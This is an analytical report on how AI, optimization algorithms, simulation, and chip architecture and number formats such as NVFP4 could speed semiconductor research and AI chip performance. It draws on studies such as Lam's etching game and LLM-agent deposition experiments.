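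In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) gives the company's specifications for one model as more than 15 watts of EUV from a 1,000-watt laser, but EconoTimes could not confirm that this was the model on display. In 2011, ASML's sources needed about 8,000 watts of laser light to produce 10 watts of EUV. If the companies measured the light at the same point, which is uncertain, Langdao has skipped several years of work on efficiency. But the EUV power of its source is still close to that of ASML's in 2011, and Langdao's staff expect mass production of the source alone to take three to five years. Experts quoted in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade.

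Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, estimate that China would reach large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2044 if it progressed at ASML's pace. They treat this as a starting point. Existing solutions, stolen trade secrets, state funding and AI could bring the date forward, while weaker suppliers and less experienced chipmakers could delay it. They expect AI to help with software, simulation and getting more from each experiment, but think physical experiments will still limit much of the work.

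Other groups hope to generate EUV light without tin, which would keep tin off the collector mirror. The American company xLight wants to produce the light with a particle accelerator and pipe it into ASML's machines, and researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on a different accelerator. AI could help find and compare such alternatives, but an accelerator is a large machine that engineers have to build and run for a long time before a chipmaker will depend on it. Low and colleagues consider these projects too early to count on.

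## Getting answers from fewer wafers

Chip research could go faster without extra wafers if each answer took fewer experiments. AI can help by choosing experiments better and by replacing some with simulations. In a simulated etching problem, an engineer and an algorithm working in turn reached the target at half the cost of the engineer working alone. Tests on real machines have so far shown clearer savings in expert labor than in wafers. Halving the experiments needed for every result would double the maximum speed of research, but some experiments, such as the final tests of a finished process, are hard to cut.

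### How an algorithm picks the next experiment

Bayesian optimization is a common method for finding good settings when every test is expensive. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describe it as a loop:

1. Test a few settings, often chosen at random.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the result of every untested setting, and how far off each prediction could be.
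3. Score the untested settings, with extra points for a good prediction and for a large uncertainty.
4. Test the setting with the highest score, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Suppose that settings typically differ from the average result by 10 points, and that the only one tested so far came out 8 points above average. For another setting, whose result has a correlation of c with the tested one, the model gives:

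prediction = 8 × c points above average

uncertainty = 10 × √(1 − c²) points

For a very similar setting (c = 0.9), the prediction is 7.2 points above average, with an uncertainty of 4.4. For a very different setting (c = 0.1), the prediction is 0.8 points above average, with an uncertainty of almost 10.

One common rule scores each setting by adding the prediction to a multiple of the uncertainty. With a multiple of 1, the similar setting scores 11.6 and the different one 10.7, so the algorithm refines what already works. Raising the multiple to 2 changes the scores to 15.9 and 20.7, so the algorithm explores the different setting instead.

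This works well with two or three settings but gets harder with more. Testing every combination of just three values for each of 11 settings would take 177,147 tests. A few dozen tests give the model almost no information about most of these combinations, and the algorithm can spend a lot of money testing hopeless ones.

### Lam's etching game

Kanarik and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with human engineers in a game. The task was to use a simulated machine to etch a hole about 2,500 nanometers deep into silicon dioxide, through an opening 200 nanometers wide. Players chose a recipe, a value for each of the machine's 11 settings. They received six measurements and a picture of the hole's cross-section, and won when all six measurements were within their target ranges.

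Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and the measurements. Each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine, so a batch of four recipes came to $5,000. The team based these prices on Lam's actual costs. In 35,000 random trials, about one recipe (0.003%) met the target. With so few successes, the true odds could be quite different from 0.003%.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three senior (more than seven years of experience) and three junior (less than one year). They progressed quickly during rough tuning, then struggled during fine-tuning to get all six measurements right at once. They changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

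The team then ran three versions of Bayesian optimization 100 times each. The algorithms had no knowledge of etching, could not use the pictures and started from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The most successful version did so in 11% of its attempts, and the other two in 2% or less. The team let one attempt continue past $105,000, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

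The algorithms did much better in a "human first–computer last" method, in which the engineer ran the early experiments, narrowed the range of each setting and then handed over to an algorithm. When the engineer handed over very early, the algorithms won in 20% to 43% of attempts. At the best handover point, the most successful algorithm reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, including the engineer's share. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024) gives the success rate as 99%. Gottscho was a Lam executive and co-wrote the study that tested the algorithms.

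The total cost rose again if the expert handed over to the algorithm later. By then the expert was fine-tuning, and each of the expert's recipes cost as much as the algorithm's but brought less progress. In *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (Alsop, 2023), Kanarik said that even experienced engineers seemed to be "shooting in the dark" at this stage.

The expert may have helped most by narrowing the ranges to search. About one random recipe in 370 met the target within the narrowed ranges, roughly 90 times the rate in the full ranges.

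### What the game leaves out

The game covered one etching step, and the result was a hole of the right shape. In a real process, that hole also has to work with the hundreds of steps before and after it. The simulated wafers varied very little, but real ones vary enough that engineers may have to repeat an experiment to trust the result. Lam identified the best handover point only afterwards, but Kanarik told Alsop that a wide range of handover points still saved money, so engineers may not have to find the best one.

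The method probably saved less time than money. Kanarik suggested that halving the cost might roughly halve the time, because there are fewer experiments to run. But the engineers ran about four recipes at a time and the algorithms only one. If the winning expert's batches were of average size, $105,000 paid for 84 recipes in 21 rounds. The combined method's $52,000 would have paid for different numbers of recipes and rounds, depending on how much of it the expert spent:

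| Spent by the expert before the handover | Total recipes | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 29 | 23 |
| $20,000 | 32 | 20 |
| $40,000 | 38 | 14 |

The number of recipes falls by more than half in every case, but the number of rounds falls by at most a third and could rise. Each round is also slow. Gottscho estimates that a recipe takes half a day in the laboratory, and that taking the electron microscope images can add 12 to 120 hours and processing them 1 to 24 hours. An algorithm that proposes several recipes at once would need fewer rounds but would use some extra wafers.

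Kanarik told Alsop that by 2023 Lam was using the approach on real processes "with good results". Lam has to develop processes to show customers what its machines can do, so it knows the problem well but also has an incentive to present its results favorably.

### Optimizers that start with some knowledge

The algorithms of 2023 failed when used alone because they included no knowledge of etching. Language models can supply some of that knowledge. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reports a test in which models had to pick the right chemicals for growing a given film. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39, GPT-4o 0.72 and o3, a 2025 reasoning model, 0.96. Models did worse on processes that the scientific literature rarely covers, which is a drawback for research on new processes.

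The films in this test came from atomic layer deposition, which grows a film by exposing the surface to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts only until it has covered the surface, so a longer dose adds no more material. Engineers look for the shortest doses that still cover the surface completely.

*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents built on o3 and GPT-5 on this task, using a simulated machine. In most cases the agents needed 10 to 15 experiments on average, about as many as human experts report when they publish a new process. An earlier method based on a Gaussian process needed nearly ten times as many, though it also had to optimize the pauses between doses. In one case where the agents had no starting point, a single hint, such as the expected growth per cycle, cut the average from 21 experiments to between 13 and 16. Half of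 the final settings gave growth within 2% of the maximum.

The agents were worse at noticing that something was wrong. In 30 runs, Yanguas-Gil added a flaw to the process that made the film keep growing with longer doses, and the agents noticed it in only 14. Their reasoning was mostly sound, but many had not tried doses long enough to reveal the problem. An agent that stops early to save experiments can miss the surprises that experiments are meant to reveal. Newer models may do better, since the two tested here are more than a year old.

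Other recent tests also avoided wafers. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that writes recipes for correcting mask patterns and tests its ideas with ten runs of a commercial program per case. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) tests an optimizer for plasma etching on artificial data because real trials would cost too much, so the price of wafers slows research on using fewer of them.

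### Tests on real machines

Leeftink and colleagues did use production wafers. They worked on laser dicing, in which a laser cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. The laser makes three passes, with 11 settings in total, and poor settings crack or chip the material. Some of the team work for ASMPT, which makes the dicing machine.

The algorithm first used only quick optical inspections. Once it found a promising region, it also used strength tests, in which a technician breaks ten or more chips on each side. The search took 174 iterations, about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer would normally need two to four weeks and two or three wafers. Automation saved no wafers and probably no time, but a technician could do the work instead of an expert.

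The resulting process cut 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for the expert's, and the chips were about as strong. An engineer then refined it and reached 4.03 wafers an hour. The 34% improvement that Leeftink and colleagues emphasize includes this refinement, while the algorithm alone achieved 8%. Most of the gain therefore came from an engineer at the end, unlike in Lam's game, where the human was most useful at the start.

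The statistical model was less reliable when nobody checked its predictions. For a version meant to be especially fast, the team took its settings from the model without running further experiments. The speed was as predicted, but 16% of the corners cracked, which was too many.

Dicing experiments also need unusually few wafers. Each cut can use different settings, so one wafer was enough for more than 40 iterations. A deposition machine usually coats a whole wafer at once, so testing a new temperature takes at least one wafer.

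Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, let a language-model agent write recipes for a real deposition machine. The goal was an X-ray mirror made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometers thick. The agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1 for all the mirrors that counted. It used the laboratory's past measurements to calculate how long to deposit each material.

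The first two mirrors were about 20% too thick. The agent had done the arithmetic correctly, but the machine was now depositing carbon about 30% faster than the recorded rate. The agent used the measurements to work out new rates, and the next mirror was off by 2.26%. After another correction, the error was 0.79%, well within the 3% limit the team had set in advance. Language model fees came to about $42.

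More thinking could not have prevented the first error, because the recorded rate was wrong and only a new film could show that. One measured film was probably enough, since the two mirrors made from the first recipe were nearly identical. The study does not show whether the agent needed fewer films than a person would have, because the team never made a mirror from a human-written recipe under the same conditions. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper lists 16 faults that the work exposed.

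### Three kinds of simulation

Simulation can replace some of the wafers used in the search. Nobody can calculate a whole process from first principles, partly because physics-based models have many unknown parameters, as Gottscho notes in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, so engineers use different simulations for different parts of the problem.

**Device simulation** predicts how a transistor of a given shape and material will behave. The software divides the transistor into small cells and calculates the electric field and the flow of charge in each. In its simplest form, the current density is:

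J = q × n × μ × E + q × D × (dn/dx)

Here q is the charge of an electron, n is the number of electrons per unit volume and E is the electric field. The first term is the current driven by the field, and the second is the current from electrons spreading from crowded areas to emptier ones. Engineers know q exactly and can calculate E, but μ and D, which describe how easily electrons move, depend on defects, strain and surface roughness. Engineers have to measure these effects on real transistors. Once they have, device simulation predicts well how the current would change if the gate were a little shorter. It is much less reliable for a new material, whose defects nobody has measured yet.

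**Virtual fabrication** predicts the shape of the chip rather than its electrical behavior. The software starts with a flat wafer, simulates each deposition, exposure and etch in order, and produces a three-dimensional model. Engineers can shift one mask by a nanometer in thousands of virtual runs and count how often two contacts touch. This would have been a natural way to study the closely spaced contacts in Intel's 10-nanometer process.

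Virtual fabrication works well for geometric problems, but engineers have to enter how fast each etch removes each material and how evenly each film grows, and they get those numbers from wafers. Lam Research's *Process Model Precision* says that calibration can bring a model of transistor fins to within a nanometer of the real shape. However, Lam sells the software, and a model that is accurate for a process engineers have already measured may not be accurate for the next one.

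**Machine-learned atomic models** predict how atoms move and react. Quantum-mechanical calculations can do this quite accurately, but the computing time grows so fast with the number of atoms that researchers usually stop at a few hundred. A machine-learned model trains on thousands of these small calculations and then estimates the forces in much larger groups of atoms. Researchers can use the model to compare chemicals for growing a film, or to calculate how easily an atom moves along a surface.

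Atomic simulations are too slow to cover a whole etching process. They advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so one second of etching takes 10¹⁵ steps, or about 30,000 years at 1,000 steps per second. Researchers therefore simulate single reactions and put the results into a coarser model of the whole process. The machine-learned model makes larger errors when atoms are in arrangements unlike those in its training data. The simulations also leave out the impurities and worn parts in a real chamber. Researchers find these errors by comparing the predictions with real films.

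### What simulation saves

Once engineers have built a simulation, another test costs almost nothing. Gottscho compares the real and simulated versions of etching a deep hole:

| | Cost to set up | Cost per recipe | Time per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching machine in a laboratory | more than $1 million | $1,000 | half a day |
| Simulation | about $100,000 of labor | $0.11 | 8 minutes |
| Neural network that imitates the simulation | $30,000 of simulations | $0.0000003 | 0.0013 seconds |

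The neural network learned from 240,533 simulated recipes. Testing that many on one real machine would take about 330 years and cost more than $240 million.

A neural network trained only on a simulation can be faster than the simulation but not more accurate. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* reviews similar work on device simulation, including a neural network that shortens circuit simulations. Such methods let engineers explore more designs, but engineers still need wafers to keep the underlying simulation accurate.

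Lam's own simulator matched real experiments only qualitatively. It could show which changes make a hole wider or narrower, but not the exact settings for a real machine. That might still be enough to save experiments during rough tuning, and Bayesian optimization could then save more during fine-tuning on real wafers.

The number of experiments a simulator saves depends on how often engineers can reuse its calibration. Suppose a new process step takes 100 experiments, and a simulator could replace 80 of them after a calibration that takes 30. The first project then needs 50 experiments, half as many as before. If five similar projects share the calibration, they need an average of 26 each. If every project uses a new material and needs a new calibration, each still needs 50.

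Vendors describe such savings more often than they measure them. In October 2026, Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* promoted a calibrated simulation of memory chips as a way to raise yield "with less wafer experimentation". A forecaster would need to know how many wafers engineers used with and without the simulation.

### From saved experiments to a higher ceiling

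If each answer takes half as many experiments, a cleanroom can produce twice as many answers. In the strict formula, this has the same effect as doubling the physical inputs, K. If e is the number of answers that researchers get from the experiments that used to give one, the formula becomes:

research input = [α(e × K)^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With unlimited cognitive labor, this approaches e × K × α^(1/ρ), so the ceiling rises in proportion to e. With a physical share of 34% and a ρ of −0.4, halving the number of experiments needed raises the ceiling for semiconductor companies from about 14.5 times today's speed to 29 times. For machinery companies, it rises from 8.5 times to 17 times.

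Halving the experiments would make semiconductor research only 24% faster with today's amount of cognitive labor, but 67% faster with 100 times as much. Under the mild formula, the gain is 27% regardless of the amount of cognitive labor.

These figures assume that every kind of experiment becomes more efficient. If some experiments are as necessary as before, they take up a growing share of the cleanroom. The table shows how many times the effective supply of experiments would increase:

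| Share of experimental work that nobody can reduce | Other experiments cut by half | Other experiments cut to a tenth | Other experiments eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 10 | unlimited |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Reliability tests and final runs through the whole process are probably hard to reduce. If they make up 30% of the work, even a tenfold cut in everything else raises the ceiling only 2.7-fold, from 14.5 to about 39.

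A forecaster also risks counting the same saving twice, because ρ already describes how easily thinking can replace experiments. A ceiling of 14.5 means that, with unlimited thinking, researchers could keep up today's pace with about a fifteenth of today's experiments, a reduction of almost four halvings. If the forecaster's estimate of ρ already includes better planning and simulation, Lam's halving is one of those four and does not raise the ceiling. Raising K makes sense only for improvements the estimate leaves out, such as a new kind of simulator that did not exist when economists collected their data.

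The savings can instead help to estimate ρ. If unlimited thinking could cut the experiments per answer to a fifth but no further, the ceiling would be 5. For process development, where the physical share may be near 50%, the corresponding values are:

| Experiments still needed with unlimited thinking | Ceiling | ρ, with α at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 2 | −1 |
| one fifth | 5 | −0.43 |
| one tenth | 10 | −0.30 |

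If Lam's result held for all of process development, ρ would be at least −1, since unlimited thinking should save at least as much as one engineer with a 2023 algorithm. This fits the range of −1 to −0.4 suggested earlier for process and tool development. But one simulated etching step is weak evidence, and the final tests of a real process would lower the estimate.

### Can the savings repeat?

The savings on a single process step must eventually run out. In Lam's game, the expert used 84 recipes and the combined method used about 32. Halving that number five more times would leave one recipe, which engineers would still have to test.

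The results in the game were probably far from any fundamental limit. If one recipe in 33,000 meets the target, a player who starts with no knowledge needs at least 15 yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding one, because 2¹⁵ is about 33,000. Each experiment in the game gave six measurements and a picture, which can contain much more information than one yes or no. An ideal player might need fewer than 15 experiments, and one who already understood etching could need fewer still. Nobody knows how to build such a player, but it seems possible to halve the number of experiments two or three more times on problems like this one.

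Noise raises the minimum number of wafers needed in real experiments. Confirming a small improvement in yield can take dozens of wafers, even when engineers already know which change to test. Equipment also changes over time. Kanarik told Alsop that a recipe from three years ago would probably give a different result today because of variables that nobody measures. She therefore expects relevant data to remain scarce even if an algorithm can learn from every past experiment. The carbon rate in Penkov's records is an example.

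Savings last longer when knowledge carries over from one project to the next. Leeftink and colleagues started their search on production wafers with what the algorithm had learned on bare silicon. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026), Penkov and colleagues drew a simple rule from an optimizer's experiments with gallium oxide, a semiconductor. After 58 runs without the optimizer, a person had nearly matched its best film. Penkov and colleagues report that the same person then made a better film by following the rule, reducing a measure of disorder to 163 from the optimizer's 182.

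A chip company with good records could build up many such rules and calibrated simulations, and AI could apply all of them to every new experiment. But the savings would have to keep pace with the rising price of experiments, and new materials make some old calibrations useless.

Similar savings are therefore more likely when engineers tune steps that resemble earlier ones than when they combine new steps into a working process. Lam's game is about tuning, while Intel's long delays came largely from combining new steps.

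A trial on real wafers could develop the same etching step ten times with engineers and ten times with the combined method. At the prices in Lam's game, this would cost about $1.6 million, roughly a twentieth of the price of one mask set for a 2-nanometer chip.

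## Gains from chip architecture and number formats

Between 2016 and 2018, NVIDIA made its chips about 12 times faster at AI arithmetic without moving to a new process node. The gains came from new circuits for multiplying matrices and from using numbers with fewer bits, which engineers can develop mostly by thinking, simulating and training AI models. Large improvements are therefore possible without wafer experiments. These methods improved AI chips about 60-fold between 2012 and 2022, but the known versions can probably add only another 6-fold to 14-fold.

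### How a chip gets faster on the same node

An AI model is mostly large tables of numbers called weights, and running it is mostly multiplying these tables, or matrices, by other matrices. A traditional processor multiplies the numbers one pair at a time, and for each pair it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gives energy figures for these steps in the slides of his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), all for an older 45-nanometer process so that they can be compared. Fetching and decoding take about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes 1.5, so about 95% of the energy is overhead.

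In 2017, NVIDIA added **matrix-multiplication units**, which it calls tensor cores. A single instruction multiplies two four-by-four matrices, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, so the energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1. This 14-fold saving comes entirely from the circuit's design.

Designers also **keep data close to the arithmetic**. Reading a 32-bit number from a small memory next to the multiplier takes 5 picojoules, reading it from elsewhere on the chip takes about 50, and reading it from a separate memory chip takes 640. The multiplication itself takes less than 4. When multiplying matrices, the chip can avoid most of the distant reads because it can use each number many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but requires reading only 2n² numbers. For 4 × 4 matrices,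 reading from the memory chip takes 320 picojoules per multiplication. If the chip can hold 128 × 128 blocks, this falls to 10.

**Sparsity** means skipping multiplications by zero. Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that developers can set most of a network's weights to zero without losing accuracy. But the remaining weights were scattered irregularly, which hardware handles poorly. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, recalls spending the next four or five years looking for a way to use the discovery, including one design that did almost exactly the wrong thing. The solution was to require at least two zeros in every group of four weights, then retrain the network so that the other weights compensate. The chip stores only the nonzero weights and their positions, and does the same work in half the time. NVIDIA has sold chips with this feature since 2020. Better thinking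 could have shortened the search, because the main thing missing was an idea.

NVIDIA's chips from 2016 to 2018 show how much design can achieve on one node. According to Dally's slides, the P100 did 21 trillion operations per second in 2016. Its successor, the V100, reached 125 trillion with new matrix units, and the Quadro RTX 8000 reached 261 trillion in 2018, mainly by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Dally counts all three as 16-nanometer chips, although the later two used a refined version of the process. The RTX 8000 had about a fifth more transistors than the P100, so speed per transistor rose about tenfold.

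Software can add to these gains after the chip is finished. Dally (2026) reports that six months of tuning made the same H100 chips 2.5 to 3 times faster on a standard set of AI tests.

### Why shorter numbers save so much

Computers store most of the numbers in AI models in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size and a few significant bits that give its exact value. To multiply two numbers, the chip adds the exponents and multiplies the significant bits. As in long multiplication on paper, the circuit multiplies every significant bit of one number by every significant bit of the other and adds up the results, so two numbers with p significant bits each require p² one-bit products.

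| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (the more precise version) | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The significant bits include a leading 1 that the computer doesn't need to store. Measured circuits follow the square rule closely. In Dally's slides, an FP32 multiplier has 4.7 times the area of an FP16 multiplier, and the rule predicts 4.8.

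The energy needed to store and move numbers falls more slowly, in proportion to the total number of bits. A wire uses the same energy for each bit, whatever the bit represents.

The move from BF16, long a standard format for training, to NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, shows both effects. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the format. Each 4-bit number in NVFP4 can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Weights rarely fit these values, so the chip groups them into blocks of 16 and gives each block a scale factor that makes its largest weight 6.

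Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.42. The scale factor is then 0.42/6, or 0.07, and other weights change as follows:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.07 | Nearest 4-bit value | Weight the chip uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 6 | 6 | 0.42 |
| 0.36 | 5.14 | 6 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.5 | 0.105 |
| 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding errors of 17% are common, and small weights are rounded to zero. A neural network can often tolerate this because it adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel out.

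The 16 weights take 256 bits in BF16. They take 64 bits in NVFP4 plus 8 for the scale factor, or 4.5 bits per weight, so memory traffic falls by a factor of 3.6. If a model has 100 billion weights and the chip can read 10 terabytes per second, reading all the weights once takes 20 milliseconds in BF16 and 5.6 in NVFP4. A chatbot serving a single user has to read them for every word or part of a word it produces, so its top speed rises from 50 of these pieces per second to about 180.

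Moving from BF16 to 4-bit numbers cuts the one-bit products in each multiplication from 64 to 4, a factor of 16, but real chips gain less. NVIDIA reports a fourfold speedup over BF16 for the GB200 version of its Blackwell chips and a sixfold speedup for the later GB300. The multiplier is only one part of the chip. The running totals still need 16 or 32 bits, and the wires that supply the numbers carry only four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones.

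### Where NVIDIA's thousandfold gain came from

Dally's 2023 talk compared the K20X, a chip from 2012, with the H100, released ten years later. Speed rose from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second. In 2026, he extended the comparison to Blackwell and divided up the gains again:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
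| Instructions that do more at once | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one chip | none | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The 13 is the value that makes the second column multiply to 5,000. On these figures, the H100 would have been 400 times faster than the K20X without any improvement in the manufacturing process.

The totals are peak speeds in the shortest format each chip supports, and they include the speedup from sparsity, which helps only if developers prepare their models for it. The division of the gain between formats and instructions is also partly a judgment. The H100 runs 8-bit numbers only twice as fast as 16-bit ones, whereas the square rule behind the factor of 16 implies a fourfold gain each time the number of bits is halved.

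The H100 can do ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without its matrix units, so the gain can be broken down using hardware data from Epoch AI instead of NVIDIA's judgment. In that mode, the H100 does 67 trillion operations per second, 17 times as many as the K20X. Epoch AI finds that it is another 59 times faster with matrix units and 8-bit numbers. That figure appears to include sparsity, since Epoch AI's table gives a factor of 30 without it. Multiplying 17 by 59 gives Dally's thousandfold gain. The factor of 17 includes everything that speeds up ordinary arithmetic, such as more transistors, faster clocks and higher power. Matrix units, short formats and sparsity together account for the factor of 59, compared with 400 in Dally's breakdown.

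A factor of 59 is about six of the ten doublings. This roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate, across many companies' chips, that matrix units and shorter number formats account for about half of the improvement since they were introduced.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object to measuring progress by comparing 16-bit speed on older chips with 4-bit speed on newer ones, because 4-bit arithmetic can be used for less. They say that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Holding the format at 16 bits, they find that speed doubled every 1.43 years, a gain of about 127-fold in ten years. That gain includes the speedup from matrix units, so a large part of it came from chip design even with the format fixed.

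Forecasts of the chip technology feedback loop use performance per dollar, which has grown more slowly than peak speed because newer chips cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, which removes the gain from halving the bits. By this measure, performance per dollar across all AI chips sold has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, compared with every two and a half years in Davidson's data for 2006 to 2022.

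### The transistors that new nodes supplied

Dally judged the contribution of manufacturing by performance per watt. But a new node also puts more transistors on a chip, which matrix units need. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so nobody could have built an H100 on the K20X's 28-nanometer process. Critics can therefore argue that Dally credits design with gains that manufacturing made possible.

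In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff developed a way to separate the gains due to chip design from those due to better transistors. They used data on 2,613 processors to estimate how much faster a chip should be because of its transistors alone, then divided the actual improvement by that estimate. They call the result the chip specialization return, which equals 1 when design added nothing.

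Most of their results support the critics. Chips for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which leaves a return of 1.7. On five measures of video game performance, graphics chips became four to six times faster between 2011 and 2017, but the returns were only 0.95 to 1.44. For the best video decoding chips, the return was below 1.

A rough version of the same calculation for AI suggests that design contributed something like 35-fold to 90-fold, far less than the 400-fold in Dally's account but still much more than in Bitcoin mining or graphics. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X, so dividing a thousandfold improvement by 11 gives a return of about 90. The H100's clock also runs about 2.5 times as fast. If all of that increase came from better transistors, the return would be about 36.

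The difference probably arises because AI developers can change the calculation. A Bitcoin chip has to compute a fixed function exactly, and a single wrong bit makes the answer worthless. A neural network can work with low-precision numbers and with some of its weights removed, and developers can retrain it to suit the chip.

The extra transistors still mattered, and they may become scarcer. Blackwell is about five times as fast as the H100 but has more than 200 billion transistors, according to MUFG's *Huangs Law Replaces Moores Law Using Software on a Chip* (2026). Its speed per transistor has only doubled, about what the move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would achieve by itself. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) points out that rising transistor density created the opportunity for specialized chips and that this growth is slowing. The slowdown already shows in Blackwell,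 which got most of its additional transistors by using two pieces of silicon, which take up twice as much of a wafer.

### Training models in four bits

Short formats are easier to use for running a finished model than for training one. Training changes the weights in many tiny steps, and rounding can erase these changes or push them all in the same direction.

In a realistic-scale test described in its 2025 report, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), once mostly in the 4-bit format NVFP4 and once mostly in 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on a demanding multiple-choice exam, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics but worse at programming, where it scored 56.7% against 59.5%. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher than the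 8-bit model's for most of the training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

Several techniques made this possible. One rounds each number up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. A value of 1.2 becomes 1 in 60% of cases and 1.5 in the other 40%, so the average is still 1.2 and small changes aren't lost. Another mixes the numbers in a block before rounding, to spread out extreme values. A block with one value of 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4, which a 4-bit format represents easily. NVIDIA also kept 16% of the main layers in 16 bits. Training got worse when the team removed any one of these techniques, and it failed when every layer used 4 bits.

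In 2026, NVIDIA used the format for much larger models, one with 120 billion weights (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026) and one with 550 billion, trained on 20 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The larger model's loss averaged less than 0.4% above that of comparison runs in 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (May 2025) suggested that even 8-bit training might not become standard until about 2028. NVIDIA has moved faster, but it sells the chips that make 4-bit training worthwhile, so other developers may be slower.

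In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several research groups. For a model with 8 billion weights, their recipe had a loss gap of just under 1.2%, 0.24 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. For a model with 30 billion weights, the gap was about 0.8%, 0.36 points smaller than with NVIDIA's. But when they used 4 bits in every layer, the smaller model's training still broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They suspect that some layers need more than 4 bits of precision, whatever rounding method is used.

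Those layers limit the speedup. If they account for 15% of the computing time, making everything else four times faster makes training only 2.8 times faster (1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4)). If a shorter format doubled the speed of the rest again, the total speedup would rise only to 3.9 times.

Finished models also lose a little accuracy at 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the 16-bit version of a model with the released 4-bit version on 13 tests. Scores fell on seven, rose on four and stayed the same on two, with an average change of −0.15 percentage points. The largest drop, from 24.4% to 22.1%, was on a test of using a computer's command line. Some of these differences are probably noise, but developers already have to work hard to keep losses this small at 4 bits, which is still well above the theoretical minimum.

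### Training runs in place of wafers

To test whether a new format works, researchers must train models with it, so computing power replaces wafers as the scarce input. By a common rule, training takes six operations per active weight per token, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations for NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations per second, the run takes 500,000 GPU-hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 GPUs. The 8-bit training run used for comparison takes at least as long.

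Smaller tests take much less computing time. The 30-billion-weight model that Agrusa and colleagues trained uses only about 3 billion weights for each token, so a run of a trillion tokens takes about 12,500 GPU-hours, or half a day on 1,000 GPUs. But small tests can mislead. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that short runs can reveal a disastrous recipe but can't show which of several good ones will keep doing well in longer runs.

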